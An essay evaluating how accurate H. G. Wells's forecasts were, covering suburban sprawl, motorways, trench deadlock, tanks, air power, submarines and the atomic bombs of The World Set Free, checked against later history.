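# How accurate were H. G. Wells's predictions?

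## How Wells forecast, and what he said about suburbs

H. G. Wells (1866–1946) was an English novelist and social critic with a training in biology. Most readers know him for scientific romances such as *The Time Machine* and *The War of the Worlds*, but for more than forty years he also published forecasts of how people would travel, where they would live, how they would fight and who would govern them. He began in earnest with *Anticipations* (1901, second edition 1902), a non-fiction book about the coming century that first ran as magazine articles and then became a bestseller. He defended forecasting in a lecture, *The Discovery of the Future* (1902, reprinted 1913), and partly withdrew that defence in a travel book, *The Future in America* (1906).

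Several of Wells's most famous predictions come from novels rather than forecasts. *The World Set Free* (1914) includes atomic bombs, and *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933) is written as a history book from the future. Much of his other work was campaigning, above all for a single world government. A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen, so it can be scored as right or wrong. But a novelist can put a machine in a story without expecting anyone to build it, and a campaigner can describe the government he wants without predicting it.

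Wells mixed forecasting with exhortation. In 1906 he wrote that he had meant *Anticipations* as pure forecast, but that before he finished he was "in a fine full blast of exhortation". Most of the exhortation concerns the New Republic, an informal movement of scientifically trained people that he expected to take over government. The opening chapters, on transport and cities, are mostly plain forecasting. A forecast counts below as a hit if it came true as Wells worded it, as a partial hit if part of it did, and as a miss if it failed.

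### Why he thought forecasting was possible

Wells had already written fiction about the future, and in a footnote to *Anticipations* he explained why he was giving it up. A story has to be concrete, he argued, so it "permits of no open alternatives". The novelist has to make one outcome convincing, and cannot show the reasoning behind it or admit that the evidence fits another equally well. Wells also thought that most fiction about the future was commentary on the present. He wanted prophecy to follow scientific method.

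In a lecture at the Royal Institution in London in January 1902, Wells tried to show that the future could be studied. He argued that geologists had recently worked out a past no human ever saw by persistently asking why stones and bones that had always been lying about were as they were. Someone who looked for causes now in operation, and examined them just as critically, might reason forwards in the same way. Scientists already did this in their own fields. Astronomers predicted the movements of stars, and chemists had predicted elements before finding them.

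Wells argued that although individuals are unpredictable, a large population may be easier to forecast than one person because individual differences average out. He compared people to a cartload of sand. Anyone can predict fairly well what shape the heap will take, even though nobody can say what shape a particular grain has or where it will land.

He recognized that people, unlike grains of sand, influence each other, and that a Napoleon seems able to reshape the whole heap. Wells conceded that if such men matter as much as they seem to, forecasters can say only what will follow if people act in a certain way. But he did not think they mattered much. He said that if Caesar and Napoleon had been swapped at birth with other babies, history would have continued without serious disruption. The Spectator (1902), reporting the lecture the following week, singled out this claim as bold. His answer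 is also incomplete, because panics and fashions spread through crowds without any great man to start them, and they too stop individual differences from cancelling out.

Wells did set limits on what forecasting could do. The knowledge he hoped for would be "general and not individual", so it would never predict any one person's future. It could not allow for accidents, accelerations and delays, so dates were always going to be its weak point. He could not say what would come after humanity. He also admitted that no scientific argument ruled out a new plague or a collision in space that would end the species, but he set those possibilities aside on faith.

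Four years later Wells thought that even this had claimed too much. He now held that the method was sound "on the material side of life", but that law, habit, prejudice and exceptional individuals could all resist material forces, and that no method could predict the people who made the largest decisions. He gave the spread of cities as his example of where the method worked.

### The one-hour city

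Wells came to that subject through a mistake. He had earlier used what he called the rule of three, which assumes that growth in the next century will continue at the same rate as in the last. London's population had multiplied by seven in a hundred years and was about six and a half million in 1901, so the rule gives some 45 million by 2001. To house them, a forecaster has to imagine gigantic tenements over roofed streets, with moving pavements to carry the crowds. Wells had described that city in *When the Sleeper Wakes*, an 1899 novel with a chapter called "The Moving Ways".

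Wells used the top speed of land travel to illustrate the error of rule-of-three extrapolation, which assumes that a quantity will keep growing by the same ratio. The top speed was twelve miles an hour in 1800 and sixty in 1900, so the method predicts three hundred in 2000. Such extrapolation sometimes works, and a French train did reach 320 miles an hour on a test run in 1990. But the method gives no reason to trust one trend over another.

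In *Anticipations*, Wells based his forecasts on "an analysis of operating causes", which meant finding what drives or limits a trend and then asking how that will change. He argued that cities grow where trade routes meet, and that the trade they command limits their population. The daily journey limits their area, he said, because business had always required people to meet in person and workers have to get home the same day. Wells supposed that people would accept at most two hours of travel a day, one hour each way. He cheerfully admitted that he had avoided studying the statistics on this closely.

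If people travel at speed *v* for a time *t*, the city can fill a circle of radius *vt* and area π(*vt*)². With *t* fixed at one hour, the radius in miles equals the speed in miles per hour.

| How people travel | Radius | Area |
|---|---|---|
| On foot | 4 miles | about 50 square miles |
| By horse | 8 miles at most | about 200 square miles |
| Cheap suburban transport | 30 miles | over 2,800 square miles |
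| Fast transport for the better-off | 100 miles | about 31,000 square miles |

The area people can reach in a given time rises with the square of their speed, so transport twenty-five times as fast as walking opens up 625 times as much land. Wells therefore expected the nineteenth-century crowding into cities to reverse. The first railways ran between cities and brought trade and people into the centre while most workers still walked to their jobs, so people crowded inside the four-mile circle. Wells expected that once fast transport also served the daily journey to work, it would let people live farther out.

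The densities show how far he thought this could go. He compared a city of four million people on fifty square miles, or 80,000 per square mile, with a future city of forty million on 31,000 square miles, or about 1,300 per square mile. The future city would be roughly a sixtieth as dense.

Wells said that land within reach was only "available". Whether people would move there depended on what they wanted, so he weighed the attractions. The love of nature, gardening, healthier air for children and the wish for a house in its own grounds drew prosperous households outwards. Shops, schools, doctors and what he called the love of the crowd drew them inwards. He expected better deliveries to weaken the pull of the shops, and schools and doctors to gather families around smaller centres, as was already happening at Guildford and Tunbridge Wells. He expected the love of the crowd to last and to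 keep theatres and smart shopping streets in the middle of town.

Later research supports the idea of a travel-time budget, though a smaller one. In 1994 the Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti, building on work by the transport analyst Yacov Zahavi, argued that people in very different societies travel for a total of about one hour a day on average, and that cities have spread as transport got faster. That average is compatible with a maximum of two hours. But if the typical worker travels for half an hour each way, every radius in the table halves and every area falls to a quarter, so a city with thirty-mile-an-hour transport covers about 700 square miles.

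Commuting is also slower than Wells expected. He suggested that a Londoner of the year 2000 might choose a home almost anywhere south of Nottingham and east of Exeter, which is more than 150 miles from London. Fast trains from Brighton, about fifty miles away, take roughly an hour, not counting the trip to the station. His thirty-mile circle for ordinary workers was accurate, but his hundred-mile circle was not, because hardly anybody commutes at a hundred miles an hour from door to door.

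### Roads, railways and moving platforms

All of this depended on Wells's forecast of vehicles in the first chapter of *Anticipations*. In 1901 motor cars were clumsy, unreliable and foul-smelling. Wells assumed that engineers would soon fix these problems, and he expected motor trucks run by large carrier companies, motor buses, and a hired or privately owned "motor carriage" that could cover three hundred miles in a day. He called this "fairly safe prophesying", and all three came true. He also saw that people would want a car even where trains were good, because they could leave when they liked and stop to pick flowers.

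His forecast of special roads is more impressive, because he accurately described the design of a motorway before anyone had built one. He expected these roads to be very wide, surfaced with good asphalt or some new material, and open only to vehicles with soft tyres. Traffic going in opposite directions would be strictly separated, and where roads branched, the streams would cross by bridges.

Wells was wrong about who would build motorways. He expected bus companies competing with the suburban railways to be held up by horse traffic, to win the right to lay private roads as a result, and later to join these into trunk routes. Governments built nearly all motorways.

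Wells was partly right about the timing. He thought that the separation of motor traffic might begin within the decade, and the first stretch of the Long Island Motor Parkway, a private toll road with bridges at its crossings, opened in 1908. It was about ten miles long. But he was some thirty years too early when he imagined an English reader of 1910 learning from a magazine that America, Germany and other countries already had thousands of miles of such roads. Germany had about two thousand miles of autobahn by 1940. Wells was right that England would fall behind. He called it a "lagging land", and it opened its first motorway in 1958.

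Wells also worked out how to fit moving platforms into the tunnels of London's Inner Circle railway, improving on one that visitors had ridden at the Paris Exhibition of 1900. Six platforms, each three feet wide, would run beside a seventh of six feet, filling a tunnel that he took to be twenty-four feet across. Each would move four miles an hour faster than the one before, so a passenger could step from one to the next and reach a comfortable seat near a bookstall, moving at twenty-eight miles an hour, without waiting for a train. He thought this conversion unlikely, because other railways shared the route, and preferred platforms raised above the street. But he suggested that people thirty or forty years later would enjoy something of the kind.

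Trains still run on the Inner Circle, and moving walkways carry people through airports at about walking pace, so the forecast was wrong. It was also an odd forecast, since Wells himself described moving ways as the transport suited to the dense, stacked city that he no longer believed in.

Wells was more accurate about how railways would be used than about how many would survive. He expected them to lose much of their passenger traffic to the road and keep bulk freight such as coal and timber, which fairly describes much of the twentieth century. He also expected almost every existing line to be in use a hundred years later, but Britain closed thousands of miles of line in the 1960s. He dealt with flying in a footnote, where he doubted that it would ever seriously change transport.

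### Suburbs, telephones and the end of the city

Wells's central claim was that the great cities would spread until the words "town" and "city" were as obsolete as "mail coach". He expected towns and cities to give way to what he called "urban regions", in which houses, parks, small towns and patches of farmland ran together, and he thought all of Great Britain south of the Highlands was likely to become one such region.

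Wells's prediction about the suburbs was correct. Greater London's population peaked at about 8.6 million in 1939 and then fell for about four decades as families moved out, many of them to the kind of outlying town Wells had named. He was also right that people would sort themselves into different sorts of suburb, and that the old centres would still draw crowds. He barely worried about urban sprawl, though *Has Futurism Failed?*, an article in The Wilson Quarterly, calls him particularly acute about its pathology. He described the urban region as a pleasant place of gables, roses, golf links and painted boat-houses, and left open whether working people would get anything so nice.

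The larger claim was less accurate. London's population began to grow again in the 1980s and passed its old peak around 2015. British governments drew green belts around the big cities to stop them from merging, a kind of legal resistance that Wells had left out in 1901 but worried about by 1906. He also predicted that the crowded river cities of the East would diffuse until they almost vanished from the map as distinct blots. The United Nations' *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025) reports the opposite. Cities held 20 per cent of the world's people in 1950 and 45 per cent in 2025. Of the 33 cities with ten million inhabitants or more, 19 are in Asia. About half of all cities are denser than they were in 2000.

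Wells also expected the telephone to make people less dependent on the city, because they would no longer have to meet to do business. A businessman would sit at home in his library and bargain, promise, threaten and "tell such lies as he dare not write". Households would order their shopping by wire. Wells expected the need for offices and daily commuting to decline steadily.

Both forecasts were partly right. People do now work and shop from home on a large scale, mostly over the internet, but the decline was not steady. Commuting grew for most of the century, and working from home became ordinary for office staff only when the pandemic of 2020 shut their offices. Wells's one worked example, book publishing, is still concentrated in London. He also expected a cheap and efficient post office to be delivering nearly everything within fifty years. He thought this would help small specialist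 shops recover at the expense of huge general stores with their own delivery vans, but Amazon is now such a store.

### Twenty million, forty million

The best-known numbers in these chapters are Wells's forecasts of city populations. He thought it fairly safe to assume that London, St Petersburg and Berlin would grow to "well over twenty millions". He thought New York, Philadelphia and Chicago would probably reach forty million, and that Hankow, a Chinese river port now part of Wuhan, almost certainly would.

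Wells gave no date for the city populations he predicted. He mentioned the year 2000 nearby, but only for the distances people could travel. The populations are eventual sizes, so strictly they could still come true. He also did not calculate them. His theory held that trade sets a ceiling on each city's size, and he admitted that he could think of no data from which to calculate that ceiling. The populations are therefore guesses and deserve less weight than the calculation that appears beside them.

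So far, none of the seven cities is close to the size Wells forecast. UNRIC's *The World’s Largest Cities (Are No Longer the Ones You Think)*, a summary from a UN information office, puts London at 10.4 million people and New York at 13.9 million. The only other European cities above ten million are Istanbul and Moscow, and the only other one in North America is Los Angeles, so Berlin, St Petersburg, Chicago and Philadelphia are all below ten million. Jakarta, with nearly 42 million people on the United Nations count, is the only city in the world above forty million, ahead of Dhaka with almost 37 million and Tokyo with 33 million. Wuhan is therefore below forty million too, and LuminoCity3D's *World City Populations 1975–2050* lists it among the Chinese cities likely to shrink by 2050. Wells's guess for London was less than half the rule-of-three figure of 45 million, but it is still about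 double the city's actual population.

The UN counts a place as a city only if it has at least 1,500 people per square kilometre. Wells's forty million people on 31,000 square miles works out at about 500 per square kilometre, so his future New York would not qualify. It is fairer to Wells to compare his forecast with a whole urban region, such as the chain of cities and suburbs from Boston to Washington that the geographer Jean Gottmann named "Megalopolis" in 1961. That region had 37 million people in 1960, according to EBSCO's *Megalopolis*. By 2000 it had 49.6 million, or 931 per square mile, according to an archived encyclopedia article, *Northeast megalopolis*.

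That is a settlement of about the size Wells had in mind, and even less dense than his 1,300 people per square mile. He was right about the kind of place but overestimated the population, since the region contains both New York and Philadelphia, which by his estimate should have had eighty million people between them.

Later writers have credited him with more than this. The Wilson Quarterly, summarising a 2007 article by the retired federal analyst Paul Crabtree, lists the rise of the Boston–Washington megalopolis among Wells's predictions. Wells wrote that the country from Washington to Albany would be "available" to the active citizen of New York and Philadelphia before 2000. Albany is up the Hudson, about 135 miles north of New York, and the area he described does not include Boston. He was describing how far people could live from their work, whereas Gottmann's megalopolis was a nearly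 continuous belt of towns. As a claim about an hour's journey, Wells's prediction failed, since no road or railway had put Washington or Albany within an hour of either city by 2000. According to the same summary, Wells expected cities to expand "exponentially" until New York held forty million, but he had spent the chapter arguing that they could not.

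## Tanks, aircraft and submarines

The sixth chapter of *Anticipations* is about war. In it, Wells asked how two efficient states would fight if each used the best equipment science could supply. He started with the rifle because he thought its growing range and accuracy had changed land warfare the most.

### The deadlocked front

By 1901 armies used smokeless powder, so smoke from a hidden marksman's rifle no longer revealed his position. Wells reasoned that two good shots in cover could stop a considerable force that came within a mile of them, and that a few thousand such men might hold a frontier. He predicted that cavalry charges and massed bayonet attacks would fail, and that attackers could only creep forward at night or behind smoke, digging as they went.

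Wells expected two well-prepared neighbours to end up facing each other along their whole border. Machines would dig second, third and fourth lines of trenches, and a commander far in the rear would manage the front by telephone. Observers in balloons would direct long-range guns. For eight miles on either side of the line, men would "live and eat and sleep under the imminence of unanticipated death". The state would take over transport, factories and food.

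This is a good description of the Western Front between late 1914 and early 1918. But Wells was wrong about the armies. He expected thousands of highly trained men to replace hundreds of thousands of poorly trained ones, and recruiting among the poorest workers to dwindle to nothing. The actual armies had millions of men, mostly conscripts, and artillery killed far more of them than rifles did.

Wells also took the forecast back later in the chapter, writing that real wars would "never be that theoretical deadlock we have sketched". The deadlock belonged to an imaginary war between equals, and he expected the more efficient side in a real war to win quickly, with one blow after another. His forecast of trench warfare was therefore only partly right, because he correctly worked out what would happen between evenly matched sides but predicted that real opponents would not be evenly matched.

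The idea was also not Wells's own. Ivan Bloch, a Polish-born railway financier, had argued in the 1890s that trenches and modern rifles would bring any war between equals to a standstill. Wells cited him in a footnote, but only to disagree about the border between Russia and Austria, where Bloch expected great cavalry battles and Wells thought a deadlock was more likely. Bloch was closer, since the armies in the east moved back and forth over hundreds of miles. Wells later gave him full credit, calling himself "a humble follower of Bloch" in a January 1916 article that appears in The Saturday Evening Post's *H.G. Wells’ Predictions of War*.

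Bloch concluded that the strength of the defence would discourage all aggression and so end war. Wells agreed that there would be a deadlock but not that war would end, because he thought some new machine would break the deadlock. In 1901 he expected it to be a flying machine.

### Land ironclads

Wells discussed armoured vehicles in another footnote. He wrote that armies would probably experiment with armoured shelters that men could push across ground swept by rifle fire, and his "inductive reason" inclined him even to "a sort of land ironclad". But he could picture only wheels smashed by shells and crews shot as they ran from an overturned machine. "I detest and fear these thick, slow, essentially defensive methods," he admitted. In the main text he wrote that armoured road vehicles would "perhaps" play a considerable part in the final advance, after aircraft had decided the outcome.

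The footnote ends with Wells's belief that the side that moves fastest and hits hardest will always win, whatever the defences. *Commanding the Land Ironclads*, by Charles Keller and Tom Miller, credits him on this basis with anticipating the Blitzkrieg, the fast German offensives of 1939–1941. That is too generous, because the Blitzkrieg depended on tanks and Wells was explaining why he distrusted armour.

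Two years later he changed his mind in *The Land Ironclads* (Wells, 1903), a Strand Magazine short story about a war that has been stuck in trenches for a month. "And this is war!" says a bored war correspondent. "No," a young officer answers, "it's Bloch." The defenders are tough horsemen and hunters who despise the invaders as clerks and factory hands. Before dawn the invaders send fourteen armoured machines against the trenches. The defenders assume that nothing so big can cross a trench, and they have placed their field guns to fight other guns. Within two hours their army is collapsing, and they have disabled only one machine.

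Wells described the engineering in detail. Each machine runs on pedrails, which are wheels with flat feet hung round the rim to spread the load. Bramah Diplock, a real inventor whom Wells names in the story, had designed them for farm use. The riflemen sit inside in the dark and watch a projected picture of the battlefield. They turn a knob until a man is under the cross-lines, then press a button to shoot him. The table compares these machines with the Mark I, the tank that the British army first used in battle on 15 September 1916.

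| | Land ironclad (1903) | Mark I tank (1916) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 80 to 100 feet | 26 feet, or 32 with its steering tail |
| Speed | 6 to 10 miles an hour | under 4 miles an hour |
| Widest trench it could cross | 30 feet | about 11 feet |
| Armour | 12 inches of iron | half an inch of steel at most |
| Running gear | 16 pedrail wheels | continuous tracks round the hull |
| Weapons | automatic rifles | machine guns, and on some tanks two small cannon |

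Wells did not give his machine's weight, but the armour alone would have made it impossibly heavy. Iron weighs about 480 pounds per cubic foot, so two sides eighty feet long, ten feet high and a foot thick would weigh roughly 340 tons, compared with 28 tons for a complete Mark I tank. British engineers tried a pedrail vehicle in about 1915 but, according to Keller and Miller, rejected it because of its weight.

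Wells was much better on tactics. The invaders in the story keep their machines secret, send them in together, turn them end-on to make a smaller target, and have infantry on bicycles follow close behind to take prisoners and hold the ground. The British army did little of this in September 1916, when it had only 49 tanks and about a third of them broke down or got stuck before reaching the start line. At Cambrai in November 1917 it attacked by surprise with nearly 400 fighting tanks. On the first day it advanced several miles but lost 179 of them to breakdowns, ditches and German guns. The Germans soon recovered most of the ground.

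Real tanks could break a trench line, but unlike Wells's machines, they did not destroy an army in a morning, mainly because they were less reliable and faced more effective artillery. Wells wrote that his machines would beat anything except "rivers, precipices, and guns", but he put the defenders' guns in the wrong places. Keller and Miller find the closest match to the story in Libya in 1940–1941, where British Matilda tanks wrecked an Italian army that had no effective anti-tank guns.

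Tearle (2025), in *A Summary and Analysis of ‘The Land Ironclads’ by H. G. Wells*, counts the story among Wells's most prophetic because it appeared thirteen years before the first tanks. It accurately describes what armour could do to a trench line. Whether it counts as a forecast is less clear, since Wells himself had argued that a story shows one outcome without showing that it is likely. Still, writing fiction seems to have helped him here. To make the machine convincing, he had to work out how it would cross a trench, aim its rifles and deal with guns, the problems he had dismissed in the footnote.

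Wells did not invent the tank. Inventors had sketched armoured war vehicles for centuries, and the engineer F. R. Simms had mounted machine guns on motor vehicles around 1900. Wells's contribution was to combine armour, an engine and cross-country running gear in one vehicle, and to use it to break a trench line. Winston Churchill, who backed the British project from 1915, knew of Wells's story and later wrote that it had practically exhausted what imagination could do with the subject. But the design came from committees and engineers, who took the idea of tracks from tractors. By 1942, after an unsuccessful legal fight with Major General Ernest Swinton, who claimed the invention for himself, Wells held that nobody had really invented the tank.

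Wells also kept changing his mind about tanks. In 1916 he thought that they had removed the last technical obstacle to victory. In 1927 he wrote that a tank rush was as out of date as a cavalry charge had been in 1913, and that within a month or so a few scientists could find ways to stop one. The campaigns of 1939–1941 proved his 1927 view wrong.

### Command of the air

Wells thought flying would matter enormously in war but expected little of it in peace. He reasoned that people are land animals who easily get sick and giddy and have to come down to earth to live. Airlines now carry more than four billion passengers a year.

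In his best-known sentence about flying, Wells predicted that "long before the year A.D. 2000, and very probably before 1950", someone would fly an aeroplane and come home safe and sound. He meant 1950 as a latest date, so the prediction was correct as worded, though later writers sometimes treat it as the year he expected flight to arrive. The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903, the month in which *The Land Ironclads* appeared, and by 1905 they were circling a field for more than half an hour and landing safely. The forecast was still too cautious. The same chapter describes an air battle in 1950 between steerable gasbags that ram each other with steel prows.

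He added that armies would use the aeroplane as soon as it worked. Italian airmen dropped bombs in Libya in 1911.

Wells expected both armies in a future war to send up balloons, because long-range guns need someone to see where the shells land. Gunners on the ground could hardly hit a balloon, so each side would build flying machines to attack the other's balloons. The side that won this fight would command the air, and the war would then be between "a seeing host and one that is blind". The winner could move its guns unobserved, shell the enemy's roads, and drop explosives on camps and depots far behind the front, until the enemy's line weakened and gave way.

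The first half of this happened almost exactly as Wells described. In 1914 aeroplanes and balloons were used mainly for observation. This made artillery so effective that both sides soon armed aircraft to stop enemy observation, which led to the fighter plane. Wells overrated the safety of balloons, which burned easily once airmen had incendiary bullets. He also said that flying machines would "quite certainly" carry parachutes, but British pilots flew without them throughout the war.

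The second half of Wells's forecast took longer to come true. Command of the air changed sides several times between 1915 and 1918, and it never broke the front by itself. It came much closer to doing so in the Second World War. In Normandy in 1944, German units could hardly move by day because Allied aircraft attacked whatever they saw on the roads. On the whole, Wells was right about what command of the air would do but wrong about how quickly it would decide a war.

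In Wells's novel *The War in the Air*, written in 1907 and published in 1908, aircraft fight almost without armies. A German airship fleet crosses the Atlantic, destroying American battleships on the way, and stops over New York. It bombs the Brooklyn Bridge, Wall Street and City Hall, and the mayor surrenders. But the fleet has barely enough men to crew its airships, so it cannot land troops to disarm or police the city. New Yorkers put their flags back up, find hidden guns and shoot down an airship. The German commander will not admit defeat, so he burns the city.

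Wells then explained why this would happen everywhere. He wrote that air war was "at once enormously destructive and entirely indecisive". In older wars, an army or a fleet shielded the country behind it, and the side that lost the main battle could no longer strike back. No front line protects a country from aircraft. If country A hovers over country B's capital with a thousand airships and threatens to bomb it, B can send three raiders to bomb A's chief manufacturing city. Airships take weeks to build, while battleships take years, and the losing side can hide them in sheds and woods. Neither side can finish the war, so it goes on until trade, credit and government collapse.

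This seems to contradict Wells's 1901 forecast that command of the air would win a war. Part of the difference is that the winner in the 1901 forecast also had an army, which could advance and occupy ground. Wells also no longer thought anyone could gain lasting command of the air, since the loser could always build more aircraft in secret.

The First World War came too early to test the novel's predictions properly. German airships and aeroplanes killed about 1,400 people in Britain, and nobody bombed New York. Airships also proved too vulnerable, because fighters could set them alight, and Germany relied increasingly on large aeroplanes. By 1916 Wells doubted that the raids would matter much and thought they had only stiffened British resolve.

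The Second World War supported much of his argument. German bombers killed more than 40,000 British civilians in 1940–1941 without bringing Britain near surrender. Allied bombers destroyed much of urban Germany, but it surrendered only after armies had overrun it. Wells was also right that hidden raiders could keep attacking. Germany went on hitting London with V-2 rockets from mobile launchers until March 1945, after the Allies had driven its air force from the sky. But aircraft and their fuel were harder to hide than he supposed, and the Allies won lasting command of the air by attacking airfields, pilots and oil plants. Japan is the main exception to his rule that bombing cannot end a war, since it surrendered before any invasion of its main islands, after a naval blockade, a Soviet attack and two atomic bombs. Nor did the war cause civilisation to collapse, as it does in the novel. The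 novel counts as a partial hit, mostly because Wells saw that bombers can destroy a city but cannot hold it.

An editor who signed himself "K." added a preface to the 1917 New York edition of *The War in the Air*. He claimed that events had proved the book right in essentials but admitted that it was weak on anti-aircraft guns and "still more negligent of submarines".

### "Suffocate its crew and founder at sea"

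Wells's most famous mistake was his 1901 prediction about submarines. He wrote that his imagination, "in spite even of spurring", refused to see a submarine "doing anything but suffocate its crew and founder at sea". Popular versions often print "suffocating its crew and floundering at sea", which weakens the prediction from sinking to being in difficulty.

Wells gave several reasons for doubting the submarine. He thought its crew would breathe carbonic acid and oil vapour at four times normal pressure, which would turn first-rate men into second-rate ones. The boat would be practically blind, and he compared its chance of a vital torpedo hit to that of a man who is blindfolded, spun round three times and told to shoot a charging elephant with a revolver. Surface ships would hunt it with rams, nets and small boats, and any submarine crew they caught would certainly die. He expected navies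 to use submarines at most in rivers and narrow waters or against ships in harbour, where they would only help the side that already controlled the sea.

Admiral Sir Edmund Fremantle, who wrote an introduction to Herbert Fyfe's *Submarine Warfare* (1902), shared part of this view. He agreed that a submerged boat was in total darkness, was sceptical about the periscope, and thought that cruisers moving at ten knots or more, some way from an enemy port, would have little to fear. But he rejected Wells's first objection outright, writing that modern submarines had already stayed under for nine or ten hours without inconvenience to their crews. The hull resists the pressure of the water, so the men inside never breathe air at four atmospheres. Fremantle also reported that gyroscopes had made torpedoes extraordinarily accurate, and he expected submarines to make it impossible for large ships to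 blockade a port at close range.

The war settled most of these points quickly. On 22 September 1914 a single German submarine, *U-9*, torpedoed three British cruisers in the North Sea in little more than an hour, killing nearly 1,500 men. The first cruiser was steaming at about ten knots, the speed Fremantle had thought fairly safe, and the others had stopped to rescue survivors. The periscope and torpedoes both worked. British battleships kept well away from German ports and blockaded Germany from a distance. By 1918 German submarines were operating far beyond narrow waters and sinking ships off the American coast.

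Wells was right about the danger to the crews. The British did use nets and rams, as well as depth charges, which he had not imagined. Germany lost 178 submarines in action and about 5,000 men with them. But submarines kept going to sea despite the danger, and Germany, the weaker naval power, relied on them most, which was the opposite of what he had predicted.

He made his worst mistake about the threat to trade. Elsewhere in the chapter, he argued that people greatly exaggerated the danger from warships that attacked merchant ships. He expected that telegraph and wireless messages would reveal a raider's position, stronger fleets would cut it off from coal, and it would have "a very short run". This was a good forecast for surface ships. The German cruiser *Emden* captured or sank about two dozen ships in 1914, but lasted three months. An Australian cruiser destroyed it after a wireless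 station on a remote island called for help.

But a submarine can hide after an attack, which removes most of that argument. German submarines sank about 5,000 merchant ships during the war, and in April 1917 alone they sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping. The British Admiralty feared defeat until convoys brought the losses down. Wells had considered both submarines and commerce raiding, but he never considered using submarines to raid commerce. He noticed that a submarine can destroy a ship but cannot capture it, and thought this would make the weapon unsatisfying to a brave sailor. Because they could not capture merchant ships, German submarines sank them without warning, which helped bring the United States into the war.

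Jules Verne, whose 1870 novel *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas* had made submarines famous, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. His article on their future appeared in London in December 1902 and in French in February 1903. Andrew Nash reprints it in *Future of the Submarine* and notes that scholars once suspected Verne's son of writing it but now think Verne may have written it himself. Verne agreed with Wells that air was a problem, and he ruled out underwater passenger liners partly for that reason. But he thought submarines were the deadliest of inventions for war. He had followed recent French and British manoeuvres, in which submarines slipped in, struck and got away. He expected every nation to own hundreds of small, fast submarines, against which there would be no defence. He thought they would make battle fleets useless and eventually make war impossible.

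Verne was right that submarines would be deadly, but he overstated their effects. Navies did find defences, large surface fleets survived, and the slaughter did not bring peace. He wrote about submarines sinking warships and, like Wells, said nothing about cargo ships. By 1914 few people had considered submarine attacks on cargo ships, but Arthur Conan Doyle had. In his story *Danger!*, published in July 1914, a small country uses eight submarines to starve Britain into surrender.

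In December 1911, Scientific American's *The Modern Submarine* listed the submarine, the torpedo and aircraft as the three new weapons that would matter most in any struggle for the sea. Wells might have foreseen this in 1901, the year the Royal Navy launched its first submarine. In the opening chapter of *Anticipations*, he assumed that engineers would soon improve the clumsy, unreliable and foul-smelling motor car because so many people would want one. He did not make the same allowance for submarines, but Sir Edward Reed, a former chief constructor of the Royal Navy, did. In his introduction to Fyfe's book, Reed admitted that submarines needed a much better air supply but argued that the demand would produce it. He expected sea-going attack submarines to develop further than almost anyone anticipated. He also compared submarines with airships and thought that the men trying to fly had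 chosen a much less promising field.

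## Atomic bombs, a second world war and the world state

When Wells wrote *The World Set Free* (Wells, 1914) in 1913, scientists knew that radioactive elements held enormous amounts of energy, but nobody could make them release it any faster. Wells assumed that chemists would find a way, and described the engines, unemployment and atomic war that might follow. In 1901 he had doubted that engineers could solve a much easier problem, giving a submarine crew enough air.

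### A bottle of uranium

Wells took the science mainly from Frederick Soddy, an English chemist who had worked with the physicist Ernest Rutherford to explain how radioactive elements turn into other elements. Wells dedicated the novel to Soddy's 1909 book *The Interpretation of Radium* and acknowledged that the novel owed "long passages" to the eleventh chapter. In an early scene, a professor shows an Edinburgh audience a bottle containing fourteen ounces of uranium and says that its atoms hold at least as much energy as 160 tons of coal. The uranium gives out energy as it slowly changes into lead, and the professor asks what people could do if they learned to "quicken that decay".

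His figure was sensible, since all that uranium would release about as much heat as 270 tons of coal if it decayed to lead. But half of any sample of ordinary uranium takes about 4.5 billion years to decay, and nobody has found a practical way to speed this up. Atomic energy came instead from fission, which the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in December 1938. A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split in two. This releases about four times as much energy as the full decay to lead, along with two or three neutrons that can split other nuclei.

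In the novel, a chemist named Holsten first releases atomic energy from a speck of bismuth in 1933, five years before fission was discovered. Atomic engines start to replace steam in power stations in 1953. That date was almost exactly right, since a Soviet nuclear station at Obninsk began supplying electricity to a grid in June 1954. But Wells's engines also take over the roads within three years, doom the coal mines and throw millions of people out of work. Nuclear power now supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity, and no atomic cars are in use.

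War follows in 1956, according to a preface Wells added in 1921, though *Hochgespannte Erwartung* (Payk, 2014) dates it to 1958. Atomic bombs destroy the Allied headquarters in Paris, and two French airmen set off before dawn to destroy Berlin. They carry three atomic bombs, which are black spheres two feet across. The bomb-thrower bites a celluloid stud to let in air, which starts the reaction, then heaves the bomb over the side by its handles. Wells did not give its weight, but a lead ball of that size would weigh more than a ton.

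Wells's bombs keep exploding because they contain an invented element, Carolinum, which releases half of its energy in seventeen days, half of what remains in the next seventeen, and so on. The bomb melts its way into the ground and becomes a small volcano that erupts for weeks, months or years.

A real atomic bomb releases its energy much faster than Carolinum would. If each fission causes two more, the number of fissions doubles at every step, and about eighty doublings are enough to split a kilogram of uranium. Those doublings take roughly a millionth of a second. Carolinum would behave more like a furnace, because it would release only about one two-millionth of its energy in the first second.

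Still, Wells expected people to use energy from heavy atoms in bombs and drop them on cities from aircraft. The United States did so at Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, eleven years before the date he gave. He also expected the bombs to leave the ground dangerously radioactive. Contamination was less of a problem at Hiroshima, where the bomb exploded high in the air, than at Bikini Atoll, where American tests left the islands unsafe to resettle. The atomic bomb counts as a partial hit, because Wells was right about the weapon and its use but wrong about how it would work.

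It is less clear whether he meant it as a forecast. In the 1921 preface, Wells treated atomic energy as a real possibility but would not commit to a date, writing that 1956, "or for that matter 2056", might be soon enough. He called himself "rather a slow prophet" and admitted that he tended to date events late to avoid shocking sceptical readers.

Wells was prouder of having predicted the war itself. In the novel, Germany and its allies attack a Slav confederacy, and France and Britain come to its aid. Wells pointed out that his predictions about the alliances and about Britain sending an army to the Continent had come true within six months of publication. Payk is less impressed, because any newspaper reader before 1914 knew about those alliances. Wells conceded that "the misses in the story far outnumber the hits".

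### What Szilard took from the novel

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read *The World Set Free* in Berlin in 1932. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that the book made a great impression on him, but he "didn't regard it as anything but fiction". In a separate draft, *England 1933–1938*, he wrote that it had not occurred to him that the book's prophecy might come true.

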